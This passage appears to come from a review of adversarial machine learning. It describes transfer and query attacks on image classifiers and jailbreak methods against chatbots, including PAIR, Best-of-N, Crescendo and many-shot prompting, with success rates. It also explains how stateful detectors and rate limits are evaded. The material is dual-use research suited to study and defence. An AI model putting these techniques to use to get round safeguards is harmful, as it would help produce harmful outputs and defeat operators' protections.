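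The Amazon and Google results fit this only partly. After 800 queries, logistic regression was the better surrogate for both services. But according to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression, so better-aligned gradients could equally explain that result. With 6,400 queries, the neural network was slightly better against Amazon and clearly better against Google. A simple surrogate may be easier to train from few answers, but a complicated one can match the target more closely with enough answers.

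### Why separately trained models have similar gradients

Alignment explains when an attack will transfer, but not why two models trained separately should have similar gradients in the first place.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks trained in the usual way all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Linear classifiers change little when trained on different examples of the same classes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models, trained on different sets of 3s and 7s, that have similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples. To test the idea on networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to compute altered digits and gave them to two shallow networks. The models often gave the same wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might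 be scattered through the space of images in countless tiny pockets. The shared mistakes are hard to reconcile with that suggestion, since the pockets of different networks would rarely coincide. But Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linear behaviour doesn't account for all the shared mistakes.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause lies in the data. They say ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the label very well but make no sense to people, and that a small change can destroy or reverse these patterns. Suppose the cat photographs in a collection have a faint texture that the dog photographs lack. Any network can improve its accuracy by using the texture, and an attacker can then make the network label a cat as a dog by altering that texture. Networks with quite different designs would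 share this weakness, and so would networks trained on separate halves of the same collection, as in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues.

According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile features can account for much, if not all, of networks' high accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet. This is strong evidence that networks can learn from such features, but it does not prove that every transferred attack relies on them.

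In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many directions of change, all at right angles to each other, fool a model. If the loss is linear and a change succeeds when it raises the loss by at least a fraction *a* of the greatest possible increase, the maximum number of such directions is 1/*a*², rounded down, as long as the image has that many pixels. For example, if a fifth of the greatest increase is enough, there are 25. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find the best direction, and the more directions that fool each of two models, the more likely it is that some will fool both.

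For two MNIST networks of a basic design, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random combinations of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, and random combinations fooled the target 63% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, states that a large percentage of the directions transferred, but this is true only of the first pair, where 56% did, compared with 15% for the second. The attacks were quite large, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18.

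Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far a digit had to move before each model changed its answer. In the direction of an attack, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attacker who moves the digit about a fifth further than needed to fool the surrogate will therefore, on average, also fool the target. The boundaries were also close together in harmless directions, such as from one ordinary digit towards another. The models had apparently learned to divide the whole space in similar ways, not only in the directions that attacks exploit.

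These accounts are mostly compatible. Shared features would give models similar gradients, and similar gradients would give them overlapping sets of directions in which attacks succeed. But the accounts can diverge in two cases.

Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset from MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, which also multiplies pairs of inputs. The dataset was a counterexample to the idea that attacks must transfer between any two models that are accurate but easy to fool. This fits the explanation that attacks transfer when models rely on the same features, since two accurate models may rely on different patterns in the same data. It also means that a defender might in principle block transfer without making the model robust to white-box attacks.

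The other case is a surrogate that has undergone adversarial training. Such training should discourage a network from relying on fragile features, so if those features alone explained transfer, attacks computed on a robust network should transfer badly to ordinary networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested this with 36 models and concluded that robust models make better surrogates. One possible explanation comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, which argues that fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. An attack that disturbs the robust features would then disturb the fragile ones too. But adversarial training probably also smooths the loss, which would help the attacker for the reason Demontis and colleagues gave. The result counts against the simplest version of the fragile-features theory but does not settle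 which of these two explanations is right.

Shared features are probably the best available explanation for why models are similar, but gradient alignment is more useful for predicting whether a particular attack will transfer.

### How attackers improve transfer

An iterative attack can fit its surrogate too closely. As the attacker takes more steps, the loss on the surrogate keeps rising, but some of the later gains may come from its quirks, which the target doesn't share. Most methods of improving transfer are designed to remove these quirks from the gradient.

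With momentum, the attacker follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the newest one:

v_new = μ · v_old + ∇L / ‖∇L‖

The attacker moves each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its entry in v_new. Dividing by ‖∇L‖, the size of the gradient, stops any single step from dominating the total, and μ sets how much of the past total the attacker keeps. Suppose one pixel's rescaled gradient is 0.3, then 0.3, then −0.2. An attacker using plain PGD reverses the pixel's direction at the third step. With μ = 1, the total is still 0.4, so the attacker keeps moving the pixel the same way despite what may be a local bump.

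Another method is to randomly resize, shift or otherwise alter the image before computing each gradient, so that the adversarial change has to work on many versions of the image. A change that relies on how one network responds to an exact arrangement of pixels will usually fail on these altered versions.

An attacker can also average the gradients of several surrogates. In the three-pixel example, suppose a second surrogate has the gradient (0.3, −0.2, 0.4). The average of the two gradients is (0.35, −0.15, 0.1). The first surrogate's gradient had the wrong sign for the third pixel, but the average has the same signs as the target's gradient, so the gain on the target rises from 0.6ε to the full 1.0ε. Averaging doesn't help when all the surrogates have the wrong sign for the same pixel, so averaging near-identical models is of little use.

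Transfer also depends on when the attacker stops. The basic Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so the image may fall just short of the target's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues instead use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its wrong answer, which they say is widely accepted to improve transfer. They also restart the attack from a second point.

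Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and sorted the attacks into six categories. They found no standard way of evaluating transfer attacks, which makes it hard to know which method is best, and warned that this can bias the assessment of existing methods. A reported gain over another method may therefore come partly from the choice of surrogate, target or budget.

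### Ensemble adversarial training

Transfer attacks revealed a weakness in some early defences. Papernot and colleagues gave a network of their own adversarial training with the one-step attack, then attacked it both directly and through a surrogate:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | White-box success rate | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
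| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker with less information did better. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. The defence distorts the gradient near each image, which misleads a white-box attacker who relies on it, but hardly moves the boundary between classes. The surrogate has no such defence, so its gradient still points towards the boundary. Defensive distillation likewise stopped the one-step attack when they aimed it directly at the network, but not when they used a surrogate. In the last two rows, training on larger changes did protect against the transfer attack.

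Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect on the boundaries. Adversarial training increased the gap between the surrogate's boundary and the target's from 0.32 to 0.63. An attacker then had to change an input by about 2.27 on average to cross both boundaries, well within the experiment's limit of 5.

They then developed ensemble adversarial training, which addresses gradient masking more directly. In ordinary adversarial training, the altered images come from the network being trained. If that network's gradient becomes misleading, the attacks become weak and the network appears robust when it isn't. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the altered images come from other, already trained networks that stay fixed. The new network can't weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to classify the altered images correctly.

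According to Tramèr and colleagues, this makes networks more robust to transfer attacks. The networks may still be vulnerable to an attacker who has their parameters, because the fixed networks supply only attacks computed without those parameters. The protection may also fail against attacks built on a surrogate that differs from all the fixed networks, or on one trained on the target's answers.

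*PubDef* (2023) describes a related defence, designed specifically for attackers who use public models as surrogates. The trainer computes attacks on a selection of these models and trains the target to resist them. A small selection can be enough if attacks from different surrogates resemble each other. To test that assumption, the researchers analysed 264 altered versions of each of three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They found some evidence that the changes lay in a few common directions, but only for attacks computed on robustly trained surrogates, and three images is a small sample. The defence also depends on the attacker having nothing better than a public model.

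### Transfer to language and vision-language models

In 2023, the GCG suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed worked for many requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. One possible reason is that the developers of Vicuna, one of the surrogates, had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. They had unintentionally done something similar to Papernot's attacker, who trains a surrogate on the target's answers.

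Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, let an attacker change pixels instead of tokens. The attacker could compute an image that jailbreaks an open model and then send it to a closed one.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models. The images reliably worked on the models they were optimised against but almost never on others, even when they were optimised against several models at once. They transferred partially only between very closely related models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. The images transferred much less well than GCG suffixes.

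Later attempts have done somewhat better. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports on images computed on the open model Qwen-VL with ε = 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Averaged over four collections of harmful requests, the images produced harmful answers from GPT-4o 17.0% of the time, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.6% and from Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%. An earlier method reached between 5.9% and 11.6% on the same models. Results varied widely between collections, with Gemini's rate at 58.7% on one and 11.4% on another. All three targets were old by the time the paper came out, and GPT-4 classified which answers were harmful.

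Attackers have had more success when they only want the model to misread an image. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), researchers altered the first image in each of 1,000 pairs so that a model would respond as if it showed the second. They targeted Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier method. The new method raised the rate from 25.0% to 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, but by only 7.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 5.

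The different goals probably explain much of the apparent conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' results. To make a model misread a picture, the attacker mainly has to fool the part that converts images into numbers, and models from different companies may well have learned similar visual features. A jailbreak image also has to change how the language part responds to a harmful request, which depends more on each company's safety training. But the studies also differ in their budgets, targets and definitions of success, so comparing the 66.7% with the jailbreak rates doesn't show how much the difference in goals matters.

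Even causing a misreading is harder in a commercial model than in an open one. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to larger differences between surrogate and target. According to the paper, older methods fall short on vision-language models in general probably because they mostly disturb a single summary of the whole image. This works well against classifiers that depend on that summary, but vision-language models also use information about individual patches of the image, and the attack leaves much of this intact.

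An attacker can narrow the gap by using the target's answers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) presents an attack called VISTA that does this, and shows results from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In other examples, the descriptions only shifted towards the attacker's chosen image. Descriptions of a bird, for instance, included metallic or scissor-like features. These selected examples don't give a success rate, but they show that altered images can work in consumer products as well as through developer interfaces.

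## Experiments on attacks that learn from a model's answers

In a query attack, the attacker sends the target an input, looks at the answer, changes the input and tries again. An attacker who can keep doing this doesn't need a surrogate. The number of queries needed depends mostly on how much each answer reveals.

### Measuring the gradient from scores

If a service returns a score for every label, an attacker can calculate the loss from the scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this to measure a gradient without access to the parameters. The attacker raises one value in the image by a tiny amount h, then lowers it by h instead, and compares the two losses:

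gradient for value i ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone. If h is 0.0001 and the two losses are 0.9102 and 0.9098, the estimate is 0.0004/0.0002 = 2.

This requires two queries per value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one complete gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take about six million.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed in two ways. Their attacker updates the image after measuring only 128 values, and searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, then enlarges it to fit the image. Against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the attack caused a mistake 88.9% of the time with at most 384,000 queries per photograph. The average change was about three times as large as in Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, though still hard to see. Getting the network to label one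 particularly difficult picture of a bagel as a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

The attacker can save far more by changing all the values at once. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the attacker adds a random pattern u to the image, then subtracts it, and averages the results over many patterns:

estimated gradient = average of u · [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ

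σ is a small number that sets the strength of the pattern. Take the three-pixel image from the discussion of transfer, where the gradient was (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). Along the pattern (1, −1, 1), the loss rises at a rate of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, which contributes (1, −1, 1) to the average. Along (1, 1, 1) the rate is 0.4, which contributes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The average is (0.7, −0.3, 0.7). The sizes are off, but all three signs are right after four queries instead of six, and PGD uses only the signs.

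A different pair of patterns could have given a wrong sign, and in a large image many signs will be wrong. PGD still makes progress as long as the correct changes outweigh the wrong ones.

The researchers tested the method on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and a randomly chosen wrong label for each photograph. When the attacker saw all the scores, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one complete gradient on this network. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. In this version, the attacker starts from a photograph of the wrong class, so that the score for that class is visible, and gradually changes the photograph to resemble the original image.

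### Random search

Some attackers don't estimate a gradient at all. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, pick a direction at random from a fixed set and either add it to the image or subtract it. Their program has fewer than 20 lines. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, also searches at random but makes much bolder changes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the procedure:

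1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and chooses a new shift of +ε or −ε for each colour inside it.
3. The attacker queries the target. If the correct label's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, the square stays. Otherwise the attacker undoes it.
4. The attacker repeats this with gradually smaller squares. In a 224 × 224 image, the sides shrink from 50 pixels to 35 after ten steps and 25 after fifty.

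Each step uses one query. Squares work well because most image classifiers apply small filters to one patch of the image at a time, and a solid square fills more patches completely than scattered pixels do. In a test on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, attacks took an average of 339 queries with scattered pixels and 73 with squares.

With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception v3 and 31 on a third classifier, VGG-16. It failed on at most 0.3% of the images. The median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. Comparing 197 with 11,550 greatly exaggerates the improvement, because these attackers accepted any wrong label. The closest competitor with the same goal needed about two or three times as many queries as Square Attack.

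Random search also gets around defences that hide the gradient. On MNIST digits, a model defended by clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy against PGD from a single starting point. Square Attack reduced this to 6.1% in one run, while PGD needed up to 10,000 restarts to reach 4.1%.

### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only the model's label usually can't tell whether a small change to an image helped. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) solved this in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a photograph of the class the attacker wants. The attacker changes this image slightly while keeping it the same distance from the original, then moves it a small step closer. If the label is still wrong for the original, the attacker keeps the change.

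The attacker can tell whether the steps are the right size from the share of sideways moves that stay on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels. Very close up, this boundary is nearly flat, so a random move along it ends on either side about equally often. If far fewer than half stay on the wrong side, the steps are too long.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image. Its final changes to the images were about as small as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needed 16,000 runs of the network and 16,000 gradients. An attacker who accepts larger changes can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly looked like a cat to people, but the network still called it a Dalmatian.

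The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected move. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the failures too:

1. The attacker repeatedly halves the distance between a misclassified image and the original until the image lies almost on the boundary.
2. The attacker tries random small changes around this point, 100 in the first round and more in later ones. A change counts as positive if the answer stays wrong and negative if it becomes correct. The average gives the approximate direction of the gradient.
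3. The attacker takes a long step in that direction, shortening it until the answer is wrong, and returns to the first stage.

The table shows how far the attacker still had to change the image after a given number of queries. Each figure is the largest change to any pixel value, taken as the median over the test images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The targets were two ResNet classifiers.

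| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
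| ImageNet, chosen label | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

On ImageNet, making a model give a chosen label is much harder than making it give any wrong label. Even after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's change to the image is 13 times as large. In *SurFree*, Maho (2021) traces the ideas behind these attacks to research on attacking protected images that goes back to 1997, including one method very similar to HopSkipJump.

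Attackers can also estimate a score from labels alone by adding random noise to the same image many times and counting how often the label they want appears. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* tested this method and succeeded 90% of the time, with a median of 2.7 million queries. The same researchers needed 11,550 queries when they could see full scores, so hiding the scores made their attack take more than 200 times as many. Hiding scores still hinders attackers, but better label-only methods have since reduced the effect.

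### Language models that search for jailbreaks

Against a chatbot, where the input is text, the attacker can use other language models to propose changes and judge whether they helped. PAIR, the method in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), works as follows:

1. An attacker model writes a prompt intended to get a forbidden answer.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge model reads the prompt and the reply and rates how well the attempt worked.
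4. The attacker model reads the reply and the rating, and writes a better prompt.

PAIR gives the attacker model the whole history but sends the target each prompt in a new conversation. It is therefore not a multi-turn attack, although it takes many messages.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same research and reports jailbreaks within 20 queries, which it calls a more than 250-fold improvement over GCG. The comparison is a bit unfair because GCG's trials can run on the attacker's own computer, while all of PAIR's queries go to the target, where the operator can log them. However, PAIR's prompts are readable text, which is harder to filter out than GCG's strings of odd tokens.

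TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) extends the search by having the attacker model write several revisions of each prompt. A judge discards revisions that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target. Only the highest-rated prompts continue to the next round.

In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), the attacker model has to write out its reasoning before each new prompt. The researchers found that this made it respond better to feedback. They gave it no sample jailbreaks, because samples push the model towards the strategies they contain. Their judge rejects replies that are harmful but vague or off-topic. A lenient judge would be a problem for the attacker as well as for anyone measuring the attack, because the search would drift towards useless replies that the judge accepts.

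### Repeated tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that needs no feedback except whether an attempt succeeded. The attacker makes small random changes to a request, such as altering characters in its text, and sends one version after another until the model gives a harmful answer. The researchers did the same with images and audio.

Suppose every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

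1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, this gives 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A model that refuses 99% of the time therefore offers little protection against someone who can write a short program and run it for an afternoon. The same model can have an attack success rate of 1% when measured per attempt and 63% when measured per target, with 100 attempts at each target.

Luck plays a large part. When the researchers resent each successful prompt 100 times, they got harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. When they repeated the test at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words, some prompts worked consistently and others consistently failed. The exact wording evidently matters too, so the researchers' conclusion that the attack exploits randomness in the system instead of finding reliable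 jailbreaks seems slightly too strong.

Measured curves differ from the formula, mainly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries at each, the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of the requests, and the figure cannot exceed 50%. The easy requests succeed early, and the remaining tries go to the hard ones.

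Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. Early results suggested a power law, in which doubling the number of tries always has the same proportional effect. Later work claimed that the power law gives way to exponential growth when the number of tries is very large. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and argues that the change to exponential growth may come from small test sets. With a short list of requests, only the hardest one or two are left in the end, and the average then follows their curve. The shape of the curve affects any attempt to predict the result of 1,000 tries from 100. One recent method makes this prediction by assuming a particular spread of success rates.

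The formula also fails when the tries aren't really different. Sending the same prompt 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer is just one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come from randomness in the prompt, the target or its defence. The paper calculates the success rate from M recorded tries, of which k succeeded. If someone picks N of them at random, the chance of including a success is

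1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in ten tries, a random five include at least one success 78% of the time. This is always correct for the recorded tries, but it predicts an attacker's success only if the tries were genuinely different.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

Both formulas apply only if nobody intervenes. But a query attack on an image sends the model many nearly identical pictures, and in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector for this pattern. A network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and similar-looking images get similar lists. The detector stores these lists for each user and measures the average distance from each new query to that user's nearest stored lists. If the distance is too small, the operator can ban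 the account. The attacker can open another, but this may require a new credit card or phone number, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner measure the defence by how many accounts one successful attack uses up.

They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of images a customer sends. For an honest customer who sends 1,000 unrelated images, that chance is 63% if the alarms are independent. It would probably be much higher for customers who upload frames from a video. The researchers acknowledge that real services may need a lower false-alarm rate.

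They also tried to defeat their own detector with query blinding. The attacker disguises each image so that the queries look unrelated, but can still infer the model's answers for the original images from its answers for the disguised ones. They reported that the detector withstood this. Later adaptive attackers defeated several published detectors of the same general kind. In an attack called OARS, the attacker first sends test queries to find out how similar two images can be before the detector reacts, then makes the real queries just different enough to avoid detection.

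Attackers can also mix their queries with innocent ones or spread them over several accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) considers both tactics, as well as cases where the detector sees only some of the attacker's queries. It looks at how the model's scores change over time as well as how similar the images are.

Even a perfect detector of long query series would miss an attacker who needs only a few queries. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that a 2017 attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, took about 20,000 queries for one image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a 91% success rate on the same service with an average of 2.9 queries, using 20 surrogates and a smaller budget. Part of the gap exists because the 2017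 attack had to produce a particular label, while the 2022 attack only had to change the label, but surrogates clearly save a lot of queries.

### Rate limits and account bans

Rate limits and fees do little against attacks that need few queries. According to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. Clarifai, another image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after the first 2,500. The table applies these old figures to the laboratory attacks, ignoring Clarifai's initial allowance.

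| Attack on one ImageNet photograph | Queries | Time at 1,800 a minute | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong label | 73 | 2 seconds | $0.18 |
| Random directions with all scores, chosen label | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $28 |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 1.2 million | 11 hours | $2,880 |
| Random directions with labels only, chosen label | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $6,480 |

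Any of these is practical for an attacker with one valuable target, but only the first two are practical for someone who needs thousands of altered images. Limits and bans therefore work best when the service also hides its scores. Limits and bans also make model extraction harder, because it takes many queries as well.

For chatbots, the effect of bans and rate limits depends on the type of attack. A Best-of-N attacker sends many versions of one forbidden request, which an operator should be able to recognise, and each ban interrupts the attack. PAIR's 20 queries are worded differently and could look like an ordinary afternoon's use, so a rate limit strict enough to stop them would also block most customers.

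## Experiments on attacks spread over a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, unlike in PAIR, the attacker stays in one conversation and builds on what the model has already written there.

Suppose the cookery assistant, which may discuss only food, refuses a direct request for film reviews. A user might instead ask which dishes films have made famous, then ask about the kitchen scenes in the second film listed, and finally ask what critics thought of it. Each question looks fairly harmless alone, so a filter that reads one message at a time has little to detect. The film's title comes from the assistant's own answer, and language models tend to continue in the direction of the text they have already produced. If the assistant refuses a question, the user learns roughly where the limit is and can try a smaller step.

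### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, named this pattern Crescendo. They first carried it out by hand against the main chatbots of the time, then automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker:

1. The attacker model asks an opening question that is only loosely related to the forbidden task.
2. The target answers. Judge models rate how much of the task the answer accomplishes and check whether the target refused.
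3. After a refusal, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's records, and the attacker rewrites it. This can happen up to ten times.
4. After any other answer, the attacker asks a further question that builds on it, for up to ten rounds.

A person can do the third step by hand, because some chat services let users edit and resubmit a message.

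Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of its runs on 50 forbidden requests to GPT-4, compared with 40.0% for PAIR. With ten runs per request, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 98% of the requests and PAIR on 76%. GPT-4 was the attacker, the target and the judge, though the researchers also checked the highest-scoring answers by hand.

The researchers also tested whether the early messages matter, using a three-message conversation with the open model Llama 2 70B. The first message asks about the history of swearing in English and the second about the history of one swear word. The third asks for a paragraph containing that word, but refers to it only as "it". They measured how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure" and how likely it was to begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal. The estimated chance of compliance was 99.9% after all three messages and 17.3% without the first. When the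 third message named the word, the chance fell below 1%.

This experiment tested one mild request on one old model, and a reply that begins with "Sure" may still be useless. But the final message was the same in the first two cases, so the difference must come from the context.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also invent the earlier conversation. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes filling a prompt with made-up exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant provides it. The real request comes at the end, and the model tends to continue the pattern. This is strictly a single-turn attack, because everything arrives in one message.

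Its effectiveness follows a power law:

−log p = C · n^(−α)

p is the probability of the harmful answer, n is the number of invented exchanges ("shots"), and C and α are constants fitted to the results. Suppose that −log p is 4 with 8 exchanges and that each doubling reduces it by a quarter. The probability of the harmful answer is then about 2% with 8 exchanges, 11% with 32 and 28% with 128. A test with only a few exchanges could therefore make a model look safe when it isn't.

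Anil and colleagues found that the law held for up to hundreds of exchanges, and they jailbroke Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, among other models. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports that the same kind of law describes how models improve at harmless tasks when a prompt contains more examples. Suppressing the effect completely would probably also remove the model's useful ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

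*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again on a newer open model, Llama 3.1 8B. A refined attack in *PANDAS* (2025) used 64 exchanges and succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same model, for each of three collections of harmful requests. Adding exchanges didn't always help, and the researchers suggest that developers may have trained some newer models to resist many-shot prompts of a particular length.

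### Human attackers

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experts to jailbreak defended models through an ordinary chat window, and compared them with six automated attacks on four defences. According to *M2S* (2025), the experts succeeded on more than 70% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, while strong defences kept automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. The experts also defeated RMU, a method intended to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and recovered biological information that it should have removed. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, averaging about five prompts each.

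These figures don't show how much the extra messages helped, because people carried out the multi-message attacks while programs carried out the single-message ones. A skilled person limited to a single message might also have beaten the programs. *M2S* makes this more plausible, since it turns such multi-message conversations into single prompts and reports that these help close the gap between single-message and multi-message attacks.

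### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Companies have since replaced the models in those 2024 studies. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five published multi-turn attacks on newer ones, using 159 HarmBench requests. They found that much of what papers report depends on the attacker's budget and on who judges success. X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan and revise a conversation, succeeded on 56.6% of the requests to GPT-5 with its original settings, but on 31.8% when limited to ten exchanges and no restarts. Another attack, Foot-in-the-Door, succeeded on 71.1% of the requests to GPT-5 according to its own judge, but on only 12.0% when three judges had to agree.

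With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo was the best of the five attacks on three of the four models in that comparison. It succeeded on 67.3% of the requests to GPT-4o but only 18.3% of those to GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's way of writing prompts with X-Teaming's way of revising them and deciding when to retry. The table shows, for a controlled budget and a single judge, the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

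| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |

Some developers have made these attacks harder, but a two-year-old method still worked on at least a quarter of the requests to every model in the table. The results for commercial models may also reflect filters around the model, because the researchers could not separate the filters' effects from the model's own behaviour.

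### Attackers that remember and defenders that forget

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied defender models doing jobs such as sorting support tickets or assessing suppliers. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacker model controls part of the defender's input and tries to cause a specific failure, such as a leaked password or an undeserved approval. Eleven scenarios involve prompt injection. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender starts afresh every round.

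Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

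The rates were still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML conference gave slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%. A broader definition of a leak raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152.

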